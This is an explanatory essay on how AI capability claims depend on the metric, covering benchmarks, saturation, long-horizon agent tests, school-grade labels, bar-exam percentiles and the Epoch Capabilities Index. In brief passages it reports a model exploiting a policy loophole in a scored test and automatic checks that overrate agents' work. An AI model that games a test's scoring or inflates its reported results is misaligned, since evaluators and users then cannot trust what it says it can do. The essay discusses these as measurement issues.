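# How AI capability estimates depend on the metric: reasoning benchmarks, long-horizon tasks and comparisons with people

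## Terms for comparing AI systems with people

The language model GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, according to OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put the same model in charge of buying produce for a simulated wholesaler. It earned an average of $7,749 over 90 days, compared with $6,412 for a simple, fixed buying rule and $10,795 for a program that follows experienced buyers' practice.

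AI capability evaluation tests what AI systems can do. Developers use the results to track progress, and regulators and customers use them to decide which uses a system is fit for. The field's main tool, the benchmark, dates from the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had spent years funding machine translation and computer vision research and wanted a way to check the researchers' confident promises. DARPA gave every team the same narrow problem and the same public training data, then scored the results on data that no team had seen. This worked well for systems with one task, such as reading handwritten digits. Language models, however, are given dozens of unrelated tests, and readers expect the scores together to show how capable a model is. Consistent practices for this were only beginning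 to emerge in 2026, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST.

### Benchmarks and what they measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The score is the number that the rule produces. GSM8K, for instance, is a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems, and its score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answers. In SMB Bench, the wholesale simulation, the score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter.

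*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of math word problems, that phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Unlike length, which a ruler measures in definite units, "reasoning" has no unit, so a test can measure it only indirectly (*The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity. They judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people extend its results to "logical reasoning".

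An older test shows that a score can reflect something other than the ability a test is said to measure. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks which of two things a pronoun refers to, such as whether the "it" that needs repair is a roof or a tree, and its designers meant it to require common sense. According to Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, researchers in 2021 scrambled the sentences into nonsense and gave them to the language model RoBERTa. It still picked the expected answer at least 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary text mentions repairing roofs more often than repairing trees, and that association alone could be enough to get some of the answers right.

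Benchmarks also wear out. Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a set of some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, is the usual example: several leading models pass 90%, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out with no MMLU score at all. (A developer can have other reasons for leaving out a score, so omission by itself proves little.)

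Whether a benchmark counts as saturated depends partly on how much noise one assumes. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap. They convert this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top models' scores converge. By this measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied showed saturation. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the five best scores in OpenAI's table range from 93.7% to 96.0%, which gives an index of about 0.93, or "very high" saturation. But the formula deliberately uses the square root of the number of questions, here about 14, instead of the full number. Using all 198 would lower the index to about 0.34, or "moderate" saturation.

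Saturation is different from reaching human level. A human baseline is the performance or completion time of a stated group of people on the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisers tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. If every leading model beat that median by a different margin, the benchmark would still tell the models apart, so it would not be saturated. Akhtar and colleagues therefore leave human performance out of their definition of saturation.

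Explicit human baselines are uncommon. Only 32.4% of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues compared models with people. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time the people had.

### Agents and long-horizon tasks

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools and seeing the results, whereas a model that answers an exam question produces one response and stops. The buyer in SMB Bench is an agent that can query sales records, read suppliers' offers, place orders and write notes each simulated morning, with up to 60 tool calls before the day moves on.

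A bare model can do none of that, because it only turns text into more text. The scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Many authors also call it a harness. In SMB Bench, each morning starts a new conversation, so the buyer's only information about last week comes from the database and from a notebook that the scaffold keeps for it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* concludes that any test of "an agent" tests the model and scaffold together.

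A long-horizon task requires many dependent steps, so early choices and errors affect later ones. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives the agent a fictional software company with $1 million in cash and no customers to run for 500 simulated days. Setting the price too high in the first month later causes cancellations and a poor reputation, and that reputation makes new customers harder to win. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is a similar one-year test built around staff, contracts and a growing payroll. AA-Briefcase, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026), instead uses multi-week office projects with many linked tasks and thousands of source files.

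Planning is choosing a sequence of actions based on their later consequences, before or while acting. For example, a buyer is planning if they order on Monday for Wednesday's customers because they know the supplier needs two days. Planning also includes revising the sequence, and ARC Prize describes planning as mapping a path from the current state to a goal and correcting course as new information appears. Long-horizon tasks nearly always require planning, though an agent can fail one for simpler reasons, such as a malformed command or a lost note.

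### Three senses of "long"

People call a task long because it takes many steps, because it would take a person many hours, or because the consequences of an action arrive late. A task that is long in one of these senses may not be long in the others.

A task can have many steps without taking many hours. The people who tested ARC-AGI-3 got through roughly nine games in a 90-minute session, about ten minutes per game, yet the record of one GPT-6 Astra game runs past frame 700. The game also responds to each move immediately, so it involves hardly any delay.

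The hours a task takes a person are a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. The research organisation METR measures models by the length of task they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go that a person would build up by trial and error. An agent can therefore finish a two-hour programming task quickly, and automatic tests can grade the result immediately. The "two hours" indicates how difficult the task is for a person, not how long the agent ran.

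A quick decision can have delayed results. Choosing a pension fund takes an afternoon, but the result isn't known for decades. In SMB Bench, the agent decides with one tool call whether the wholesaler will buy emergency stock when it can't fill a restaurant's order. If the agent leaves the order short, the restaurant says nothing and trims its orders over the following weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short reduce that customer's volume by two-thirds. By then the agent has made hundreds of other decisions, any of which might look like the cause. For an agent, the number of intervening decisions probably matters more than the calendar time, since a simulator can pass three weeks in minutes.

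A long task, in any of these senses, is also different from a large number of short ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

The distinction affects what a good result on a "long" benchmark shows. *Business Arena* (2026) separates software tests such as SWE-Marathon, where the agent works for a long time towards a correct answer in an environment that doesn't change on its own, from settings where feedback is late and conditions change whether or not the agent acts. Success in these software tests is good evidence that a model can keep working coherently, but it doesn't show how the model would cope with the restaurant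 that reduces its orders without saying so.

### The chain from tasks to a comparison with people

Any claim that a model is as good as a given person is an inference that depends on several choices: which tasks to use, what conditions to set, how to score the answers, how to summarize the scores, and which figure for people to compare the summary with. Each of these choices can change the result.

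The comparison depends on the choice of tasks. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects that the same measurement over all economically valuable work would give figures spread across several orders of magnitude. Task choice can also have subtler effects within a single subject. Bean and colleagues mention benchmarks that reuse questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the scores are little evidence of how a model handles awkward ones.

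Test conditions can affect scores more than the difference between one generation of models and the next. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games under two scaffolds. The first let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The second also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. At the maximum reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with the first scaffold and 98.6% with the second. Lowering the reasoning setting from maximum to low cut the score with the first scaffold to 17.5%. ARC Prize now publishes results under both scaffolds because one shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the other shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. Both are reasonable measures, but readers need to know which scaffold produced a score to interpret it. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice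 document on automated testing, lists scaffold design and test environment configuration among the extra decisions that agent evaluations require.

Scoring an AI system's work often requires judgment. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better outcome than the test's designers had foreseen, but the scoring rule counted this as a failure. Automatic scoring can also overrate a system. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

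The same agent's score also depends on how its results are summarized. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. An average can also combine very different results. In SMB Bench, the fixed buying rule's average of $6,412 combines $10,051 in ordinary quarters with $4,592 in quarters where customers or suppliers react badly.

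The human side of the comparison is no better defined. ARC-AGI-3 uses members of the public, while METR uses professionals who average about five years' experience but lack the background knowledge of someone already in the job. In Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending-machine business, the human figure of roughly $63,000 is the test makers' estimate of what a strong strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. SMB Bench has no human players either, and its "expert" is a program. GPT-6 Astra trails that program by about $3,000 a quarter and beats the fixed rule by about $1,300.

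According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a test score estimates how a model would do on further items from the same population of tasks if the test items are independent of the model (it did not train on them), drawn at random from that population, and numerous enough. Any broader claim, whether about other tasks or about an ability such as "reasoning", needs its own assumptions and evidence for them.

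The educational-measurement theorist Michael Kane held that strong evidence for one part of the argument for a test's validity can't make up for weakness in another. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applied Kane's scheme to an index of AI capability built from many benchmarks. The index tracked two outside criteria well enough to pass on extrapolation, but it failed the earlier scoring step because six of the nine benchmarks the paper could test behaved differently for models from different release years. One possible cause is that the newer models' training data included the questions.

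*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that inferences can each be sound and still not combine. One study may show that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and another that lawyers who review a research tool's memos produce good work. Both concern "legal reasoning", but the first is about a model alone and the second is about a tool with a search engine and a human editor, so the first result can't serve as a premise for the second. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of invented content because of how they had built them. A later independent evaluation found invented content in answers to more than 17% of queries.

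### Four ways of stating capability

People commonly describe AI capability in four ways. A school grade describes a model by the stage of education at which a person would perform similarly, as in "PhD-level". A general score is a single number inferred from a model's results on many benchmarks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a statistical model predicts that the AI will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. A capability profile gives a separate estimate for each ability or family of tasks.

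## School-grade comparisons and the arguments for and against them

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length argument that AI systems able to do an AI researcher's job could plausibly arrive by 2027. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, roughly equates the abilities of three OpenAI language models with those of children at different school stages: a preschooler for GPT-2 (2019), an elementary schooler for GPT-3 (2020), and a smart high-schooler for GPT-4 (2023).

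His comparisons for GPT-2 and GPT-3 rest on what each model did at its best, while his comparison for GPT-4 rests partly on exam results. For GPT-2 he mentions a heavily cherry-picked, half-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes, and adds that the model could barely count to five. He says GPT-3 could stay coherent over several paragraphs, correct grammar, do some very basic arithmetic and write simple marketing copy. In both cases he asks whether the same performance would have been impressive from a child of the age he compares the model to. For GPT-4 he cites complicated code and competition mathematics, and writes that it beat the vast majority of high-schoolers on everything from the SAT to the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test college-level material.

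Aschenbrenner used the school-grade comparison to make a forecast. He estimates that "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of algorithms, grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027. If the first increase took models from preschool to high school level, a second of similar size might take them to the level of PhDs and other experts. He estimates that models move through these levels about three times as fast as children do, covering about twelve years of a child's development in four.

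He calls the comparison with human intelligence "difficult and flawed", and GPT-4 "somewhat uneven". He also separates a model's "raw intelligence" from what it can apply in practice. He describes the models of 2024 as "hobbled" because they had no long-term memory, could hardly use a computer and mostly answered without thinking first. He estimates that GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-schooler, could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text), or a few minutes of his own thinking, and that a project lasting months would take millions of tokens.

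### Other ladders for the same models

OpenAI's executives have placed the same models at different school levels. In a June 2024 talk at Dartmouth's engineering school, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, called GPT-3 "maybe toddler-level" and GPT-4 more like a smart high-schooler, according to Digital Trends. In August 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave another version at a briefing before the launch of GPT-5, which the BBC reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

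| Model | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Murati, June 2024 | Altman, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Preschooler | – | – |
| GPT-3 | Elementary schooler | Toddler | High school student |
| GPT-4 | Smart high-schooler | Smart high-schooler | College student |
| Later models | PhD or expert, by 2027 | PhD, for specific tasks | PhD-level expert (GPT-5) |

GPT-3 is rated a toddler in one column and a high school student in another. Some of that gap may arise because people use the name "GPT-3" for different models. Aschenbrenner specifies the original GPT-3, not the much improved GPT-3.5 that many people met through ChatGPT, while Altman didn't say which he meant. A fourth comparison, this one based on test results, comes from MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, which describes experiments where GPT-3 outscored a group of undergraduates on some tests of reasoning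 by analogy.

The two men were also measuring different things. Aschenbrenner compared a model's achievements with what would impress us in a child. Altman described how the models felt to talk to. He said GPT-3 "felt to me like talking to a high school student" and GPT-5 was the first model that felt like talking to an expert on any topic. Conversation favours fluency and wide knowledge, which are language models' strengths, and it rarely lasts long enough to show whether the model could finish a piece of work. Impressions also vary from person to person. The BBC's AI correspondent, Marc Cieslak, tried GPT-5 before its release and found it much like the older chatbot, apart from minor cosmetic differences.

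Murati had limited her forecast to "specific tasks", as Golec (2024) also records in Dartmouth's own report, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*. Altman dropped this qualification at the GPT-5 launch, promising "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", as quoted by PBS. A month earlier, Elon Musk had called his company's chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in everything".

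### The case for the labels, and the exams behind it

The three ladders differ, but all rank the models in the same order and show that each step was large. Benchmark scores convey the size of those steps poorly. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but a reader outside the field cannot tell whether 16 points is a lot. Nearly everyone has some idea of how an eight-year-old differs from a sixteen-year-old, so a school-grade comparison may be the most useful one-sentence answer an expert can give a politician or journalist who wants to know roughly how fast the technology is moving.

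The labels also have some measurements behind them. For OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers gave the model a long series of exams written for people, including essays and other free-response questions. They did no training specifically for the exams. They combined the marks by each exam's published method and estimated the percentile, meaning the share of human test-takers whom the model matched or beat. A selection of the results:

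| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law licence) | ~10th | ~90th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | ~40th | ~88th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | ~63rd | ~99th |
| GRE Quantitative | ~25th | ~80th |
| AP Calculus BC | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| GRE Writing | ~54th | ~54th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5th | below 5th |

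The upper rows are good evidence of a big step between generations, but the lower rows make it hard to give the model a single grade. GPT-4 came near the top in GRE Verbal and near the bottom in AP English Literature, though both test English. The AP result also shows that Aschenbrenner's statement about AP exams is too broad. In mathematics, GPT-4 scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, a high-school contest, but only 30 on the AMC 10, the version for younger students. The gains between generations were just as uneven, with 80 percentile points on the bar exam and none on GRE Writing.

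The bar exam figure became the most famous of these results and the most disputed. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so they have to be estimated from other data. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traces the 90th percentile figure to charts from February sittings in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower, with a median of about 264 points in February against 282 in July. GPT-4 scored 298. Martínez took that score as given but changed the comparison group, which put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 62nd of first-time candidates. Among those who passed, it was between the 45th and 48th percentiles (the paper contains both figures). On the essay half of the exam, it reached only about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

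Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, who had run the original test with two colleagues from a legal AI company, stood by the 90th percentile. They told Reuters, for *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), that the figure was conservative because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which they thought had set law students back. Neither reason addresses the objection about February's repeat candidates, and the July figure seems better for comparing GPT-4 with people who take the bar. GPT-4 still passed, and the harshest of these overall comparisons placed it near the middle of the people who passed.

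### Why a human exam may not transfer to a model

Suppose everyone agreed on the percentile. For a human candidate, a good deal would follow from it. An exam covers only a small part of what a person can do, but a sixteen-year-old who passes calculus can almost certainly also remember yesterday's lesson, follow a recipe and ask for help when lost. Examiners leave such things off the paper because candidates who lack them hardly ever get that far. (Some newer benchmarks test exactly these abilities in models.) The main objection to school-grade labels is that this reasoning depends on facts about people:

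1. An exam tests a small sample of a candidate's abilities.
2. A score supports conclusions about the untested abilities only if tested and untested abilities go together.
3. In people they do go together, and examiners know this from data on people.
4. A language model gets its abilities by a different process, and those data don't include it.
5. So a model's exam score doesn't, by itself, support conclusions about what else the model can do.

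The third step describes how test makers work. In *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, the learning scientist Roschelle explains that test makers try out candidate questions on a sample of students and keep the ones that separate stronger students from weaker ones. They then check the finished test against other measures of the same people's performance. AI models are not involved in either stage. Roschelle compares chatbots to a housepainter he once sat beside on a plane, who had taught himself physics from encyclopedias. The man could talk about almost any topic in physics, but he soon ran out of answers when a question called for a deeper explanation.

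As for the fourth step, models and people take the exam under different conditions. People take the bar with their books closed, whereas GPT-4, as Martínez points out, had been trained on so much text that it was in effect taking an open-book exam. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton also argued, in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* on their site AI Snake Oil, that OpenAI may have tested the model on questions from its training data. OpenAI had checked for this by running each exam a second time without the questions it had found in the training data, and it reported the lower of the two scores. That is a reasonable guard against memorised questions, but it can't correct for GPT-4 having been trained on far more practice material than any student could read.

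OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives a further reason to expect a mismatch. He writes in *An Alien Mind* that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. Exam questions have to be easy to mark, so if he is right, a model's exam results will tend to overstate its other abilities, and nobody can tell from the exam by how much.

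In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) applied the objection to Aschenbrenner's ladder. He noted that competent high-schoolers can drive and can be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief, but that a typical one can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter. If GPT-4 were as smart as a high-schooler, he argued, it would already have been doing many more of the jobs that high-schoolers do. Several of his examples are out of date, such as GPT-4's failure at arithmetic with five-digit numbers, which is no guide to the models of 2026. His main point, that people and machines have different strengths and weaknesses, holds up better because it doesn't depend on any one failure.

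The objection shows only that some evidence is missing, since a model might still have the untested abilities. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* goes further and argues that an exam taken by an AI "measures only performance on the test itself". GPT-4's results are evidence against that claim, because it beat GPT-3.5 on most of the exams without special preparation for any of them, so a good result on one was some guide to the others. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together across models, which makes a single general score possible. It is much less clear how far this pattern extends beyond the kinds of things people write tests about.

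### The computer with the verbal IQ of a four-year-old

A case from 2013 illustrates the objection with a system simple enough to examine in detail. ConceptNet 4, developed at MIT, held a large collection of common-sense facts, each linking two concepts by a relation, such as "a fawn is a deer". In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave it the verbal part of a standard intelligence test for children of about four to seven. They wrote short programs to turn each question into a query, and Ohlsson, a psychologist, scored the answers using the test's official guide.

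ConceptNet had a verbal IQ of 100, the average, when scored as a child of exactly four. Its IQ fell to 88 when it was scored as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old. Calling it a four-year-old therefore means only that its total score was average for that age.

ConceptNet's scores varied widely across the test's five verbal subtests. Each is scaled so that the average child of a given age gets 10 and about two-thirds of children score between 7 and 13. ConceptNet got 13 on Vocabulary and on Similarities (what do a pen and a pencil have in common?) and 10 on Information. It got 7 on Word Reasoning, which asks for a concept from a few clues, and on Comprehension, which consists mostly of "why" questions. An examiner needs only three of the five subtests to calculate an IQ and has some freedom in choosing them. With the standard three, ConceptNet scored at the 50th percentile of four-year-olds.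 The most favourable permitted choice would have put it at the 79th, and the least favourable at the 21st.

ConceptNet's mistakes also differed from a young child's. When the researchers gave it clues to the word "lion" (the male has a mane, the animal lives in Africa, and it is a big yellowish-brown cat), its first five guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Its scores were fragile in a way that a child's would not be. A minor update that added about 5% more concepts cut its Similarities score from 19 to 13, a fall of two standard deviations.

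The university titled its press release "Computer smart as a 4-year old", according to Gizmodo's *No, we didn't just create an AI*. Sloan said in the release that if a child's scores varied this much, it "might be a symptom that something was wrong". The researchers had used a similar title for their preliminary papers, but in their full paper they reject the conclusion that ConceptNet had a four-year-old's verbal abilities.

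The paper also mentions a 1960s program by T. G. Evans that solved visual analogy puzzles from an IQ test. Depending on the version, it did slightly worse than the median ninth-grader or slightly better than the median twelfth-grader. Evans wrote his program for one type of puzzle, while ConceptNet faced questions that its makers had probably never considered. This difference explains why comparing the two by school grade alone would suggest that computers fell from high school to preschool level over the next fifty years.

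Modern language models are far broader than ConceptNet and easily answer children's "why" questions, so its particular weaknesses no longer apply. But GPT-4's scores range from the 99th percentile on one English test to between the 8th and 22nd on another, a wider spread than ConceptNet's.

### Reading a label as a rank

The labels could be kept with a narrower meaning, so that "PhD-level" means only that a model scores about as well as people with PhDs on a stated set of tasks. GPQA, a graduate-level science test, allows this comparison. Aschenbrenner reports that PhDs score about 80% on questions in their own field, while PhDs from other fields barely beat guessing, even after half an hour or more with Google. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model in mid-2024, scored about 60%. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0%, well above the specialists, so "PhD-level" now understates its performance on these questions.

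Read this way, a label can be checked and still conveys progress between generations. This reading also fits the aim of Ohlsson and colleagues, who wanted their IQ test to be an objective way to compare systems and find their weak spots.

Treating a school-grade label as only a rank removes most of what made it interesting. A doctorate certifies that somebody carried out original research over several years, and a rank on GPQA is no evidence of that. Humanity's Last Exam, which presents a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, states that high accuracy on the test "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Aschenbrenner's forecast also depends on more than ranks. He expects another jump of the same size as the one from preschooler to high-schooler, but ranks don't show how large a jump is. He also expects the result to be a "drop-in remote worker", a job that requires many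 abilities no exam has tested.

Aschenbrenner's own explanation for the gaps in GPT-4's abilities was that the intelligence was mostly there, and that better memory, tools and training would release it. Kannegieter doubted this, arguing that access to tools wouldn't teach a model which tool to use or which information to trust. By September 2026 Pachocki was describing models that operate computers, collaborate with people and carry out research projects, which favours Aschenbrenner's view. Still, his defence is only useful if the obstacles are named in advance, as he did. Otherwise any failure could be blamed on hobbling, and the school-grade label could never be shown wrong.

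### From degrees to job titles

The doctorate is the highest academic level, and OpenAI has since used job titles to describe what its systems can do. In October 2025 Altman set a target of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

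This is a better label than "PhD-level expert in anything" because it specifies the type of task, its length and the degree of supervision. It doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI's data show that the help matters. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at tasks set by researchers, and to estimate how long a person would have needed. Success rates rose between January and July 2026, but over the last six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. eWeek rightly interprets this as the amount of work handed over, not the number of researchers replaced.

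OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher", which it hopes to build by March 2028. Companies hire interns partly because good ones often become good researchers, and people may expect the same of software called an intern, but this is another pattern found in people. Pachocki, writing on the same day as the announcement, warned that the intelligence produced by deep learning "is not directly comparable to human intelligence". Much of the difference between an intern's job and a researcher's is deciding what is worth studying, and people still do that at OpenAI. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the coding agents wrote. This is weak evidence about the agents' ability, since a plan takes fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

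## Combining many benchmarks into one general score

A single benchmark usually can't show whether the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because it separates models only over a narrow range of capability. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an old common-sense test. A general score puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare models that have no useful benchmark in common.

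The idea has a long history in research on people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests share *g*, the general factor that IQ tests try to estimate. The similar claim about AI is that one underlying quantity explains most of the differences between models, even on tasks as different as chemistry and debugging. If so, a model's results on a few tests should predict its results on the rest.

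### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Exam boards sometimes have to compare students who sat different papers. Their tool for this is item response theory, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as a family of mathematical models linking a trait that nobody can observe to the responses that people can. An "item" is normally one exam question. In a common version of the theory:

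chance of success = σ(a(C − D))

C is the test-taker's capability, D is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's slope. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, whatever the slope.

Take a slope of 1.5 and a model with C = 1. On an easy benchmark with D = −1, the formula gives σ(1.5 × 2) = σ(3), or about 95%. On a hard one with D = 2, it gives σ(1.5 × −1) = σ(−1.5), or about 18%. Suppose an improved version of the model has C = 1.5. Its score rises by about 2 points on the easy benchmark and about 14 on the hard one, so someone who saw only the easy benchmark would think the model had barely improved.

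The calculation also works backwards, from scores to capability. If one lab reports that its model scored 95% on the easy benchmark and another reports 18% on the hard one, the two models are equally capable. This comparison requires knowing how hard the two benchmarks are, which is estimated from models tested on both.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied this method to AI systems in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They treated each whole benchmark as one item and a model's percentage score as its chance of success on that item. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out any model with three scores or fewer. They then used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to reproducing all the scores.

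Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65.

Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The ECI uses more convenient numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version also estimates a range of plausible values for each model. The two reference models have no range because every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

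The slope shows how quickly scores change as models improve. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning coding, and ARC-AGI, which tests abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the usual reason for such differences. If a test has a thousand questions of similar difficulty, it separates models near that level sharply but barely distinguishes between others. If the questions vary more in difficulty, the test covers a wider range of models but has fewer questions at each level, so its results there are noisier.

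An ECI score means little on its own. When Epoch launched the index, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledged that no score corresponded to human performance or artificial general intelligence.

### How much one number explains

The one-number model of Ho and colleagues reproduces most benchmark results fairly well. R², the share of the variation in scores that the model's predictions account for, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The model's capability estimates also track METR's time horizons more closely than most single benchmarks do, even though the time horizons were not among its inputs.

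Epoch AI looked for a common factor more directly in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It started from the data behind the index, which then combined 39 benchmarks, and kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the rest as possible, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variance. The twelve largest weights were fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Every benchmark had a positive weight, so a model that scores high on this component is better at nearly everything.

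Half is a large share for one number to explain, given how different the benchmarks are, but it leaves the other half unexplained. Epoch compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. Only one further component was large enough to be of interest, and it was borderline statistically significant. The method needs a complete table, so Epoch filled in missing scores using the five nearest neighbours in the data, which probably makes the pattern look somewhat tidier than it is.

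That borderline component separates agentic strength from other strengths. It has positive weights on benchmarks of tasks in a simulated office, on a computer desktop or in the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on benchmarks of video understanding, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues saw something similar in the scores that their model predicted badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On a benchmark that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

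Other researchers have disagreed about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies: Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a set of tests broad enough to cover human intelligence.

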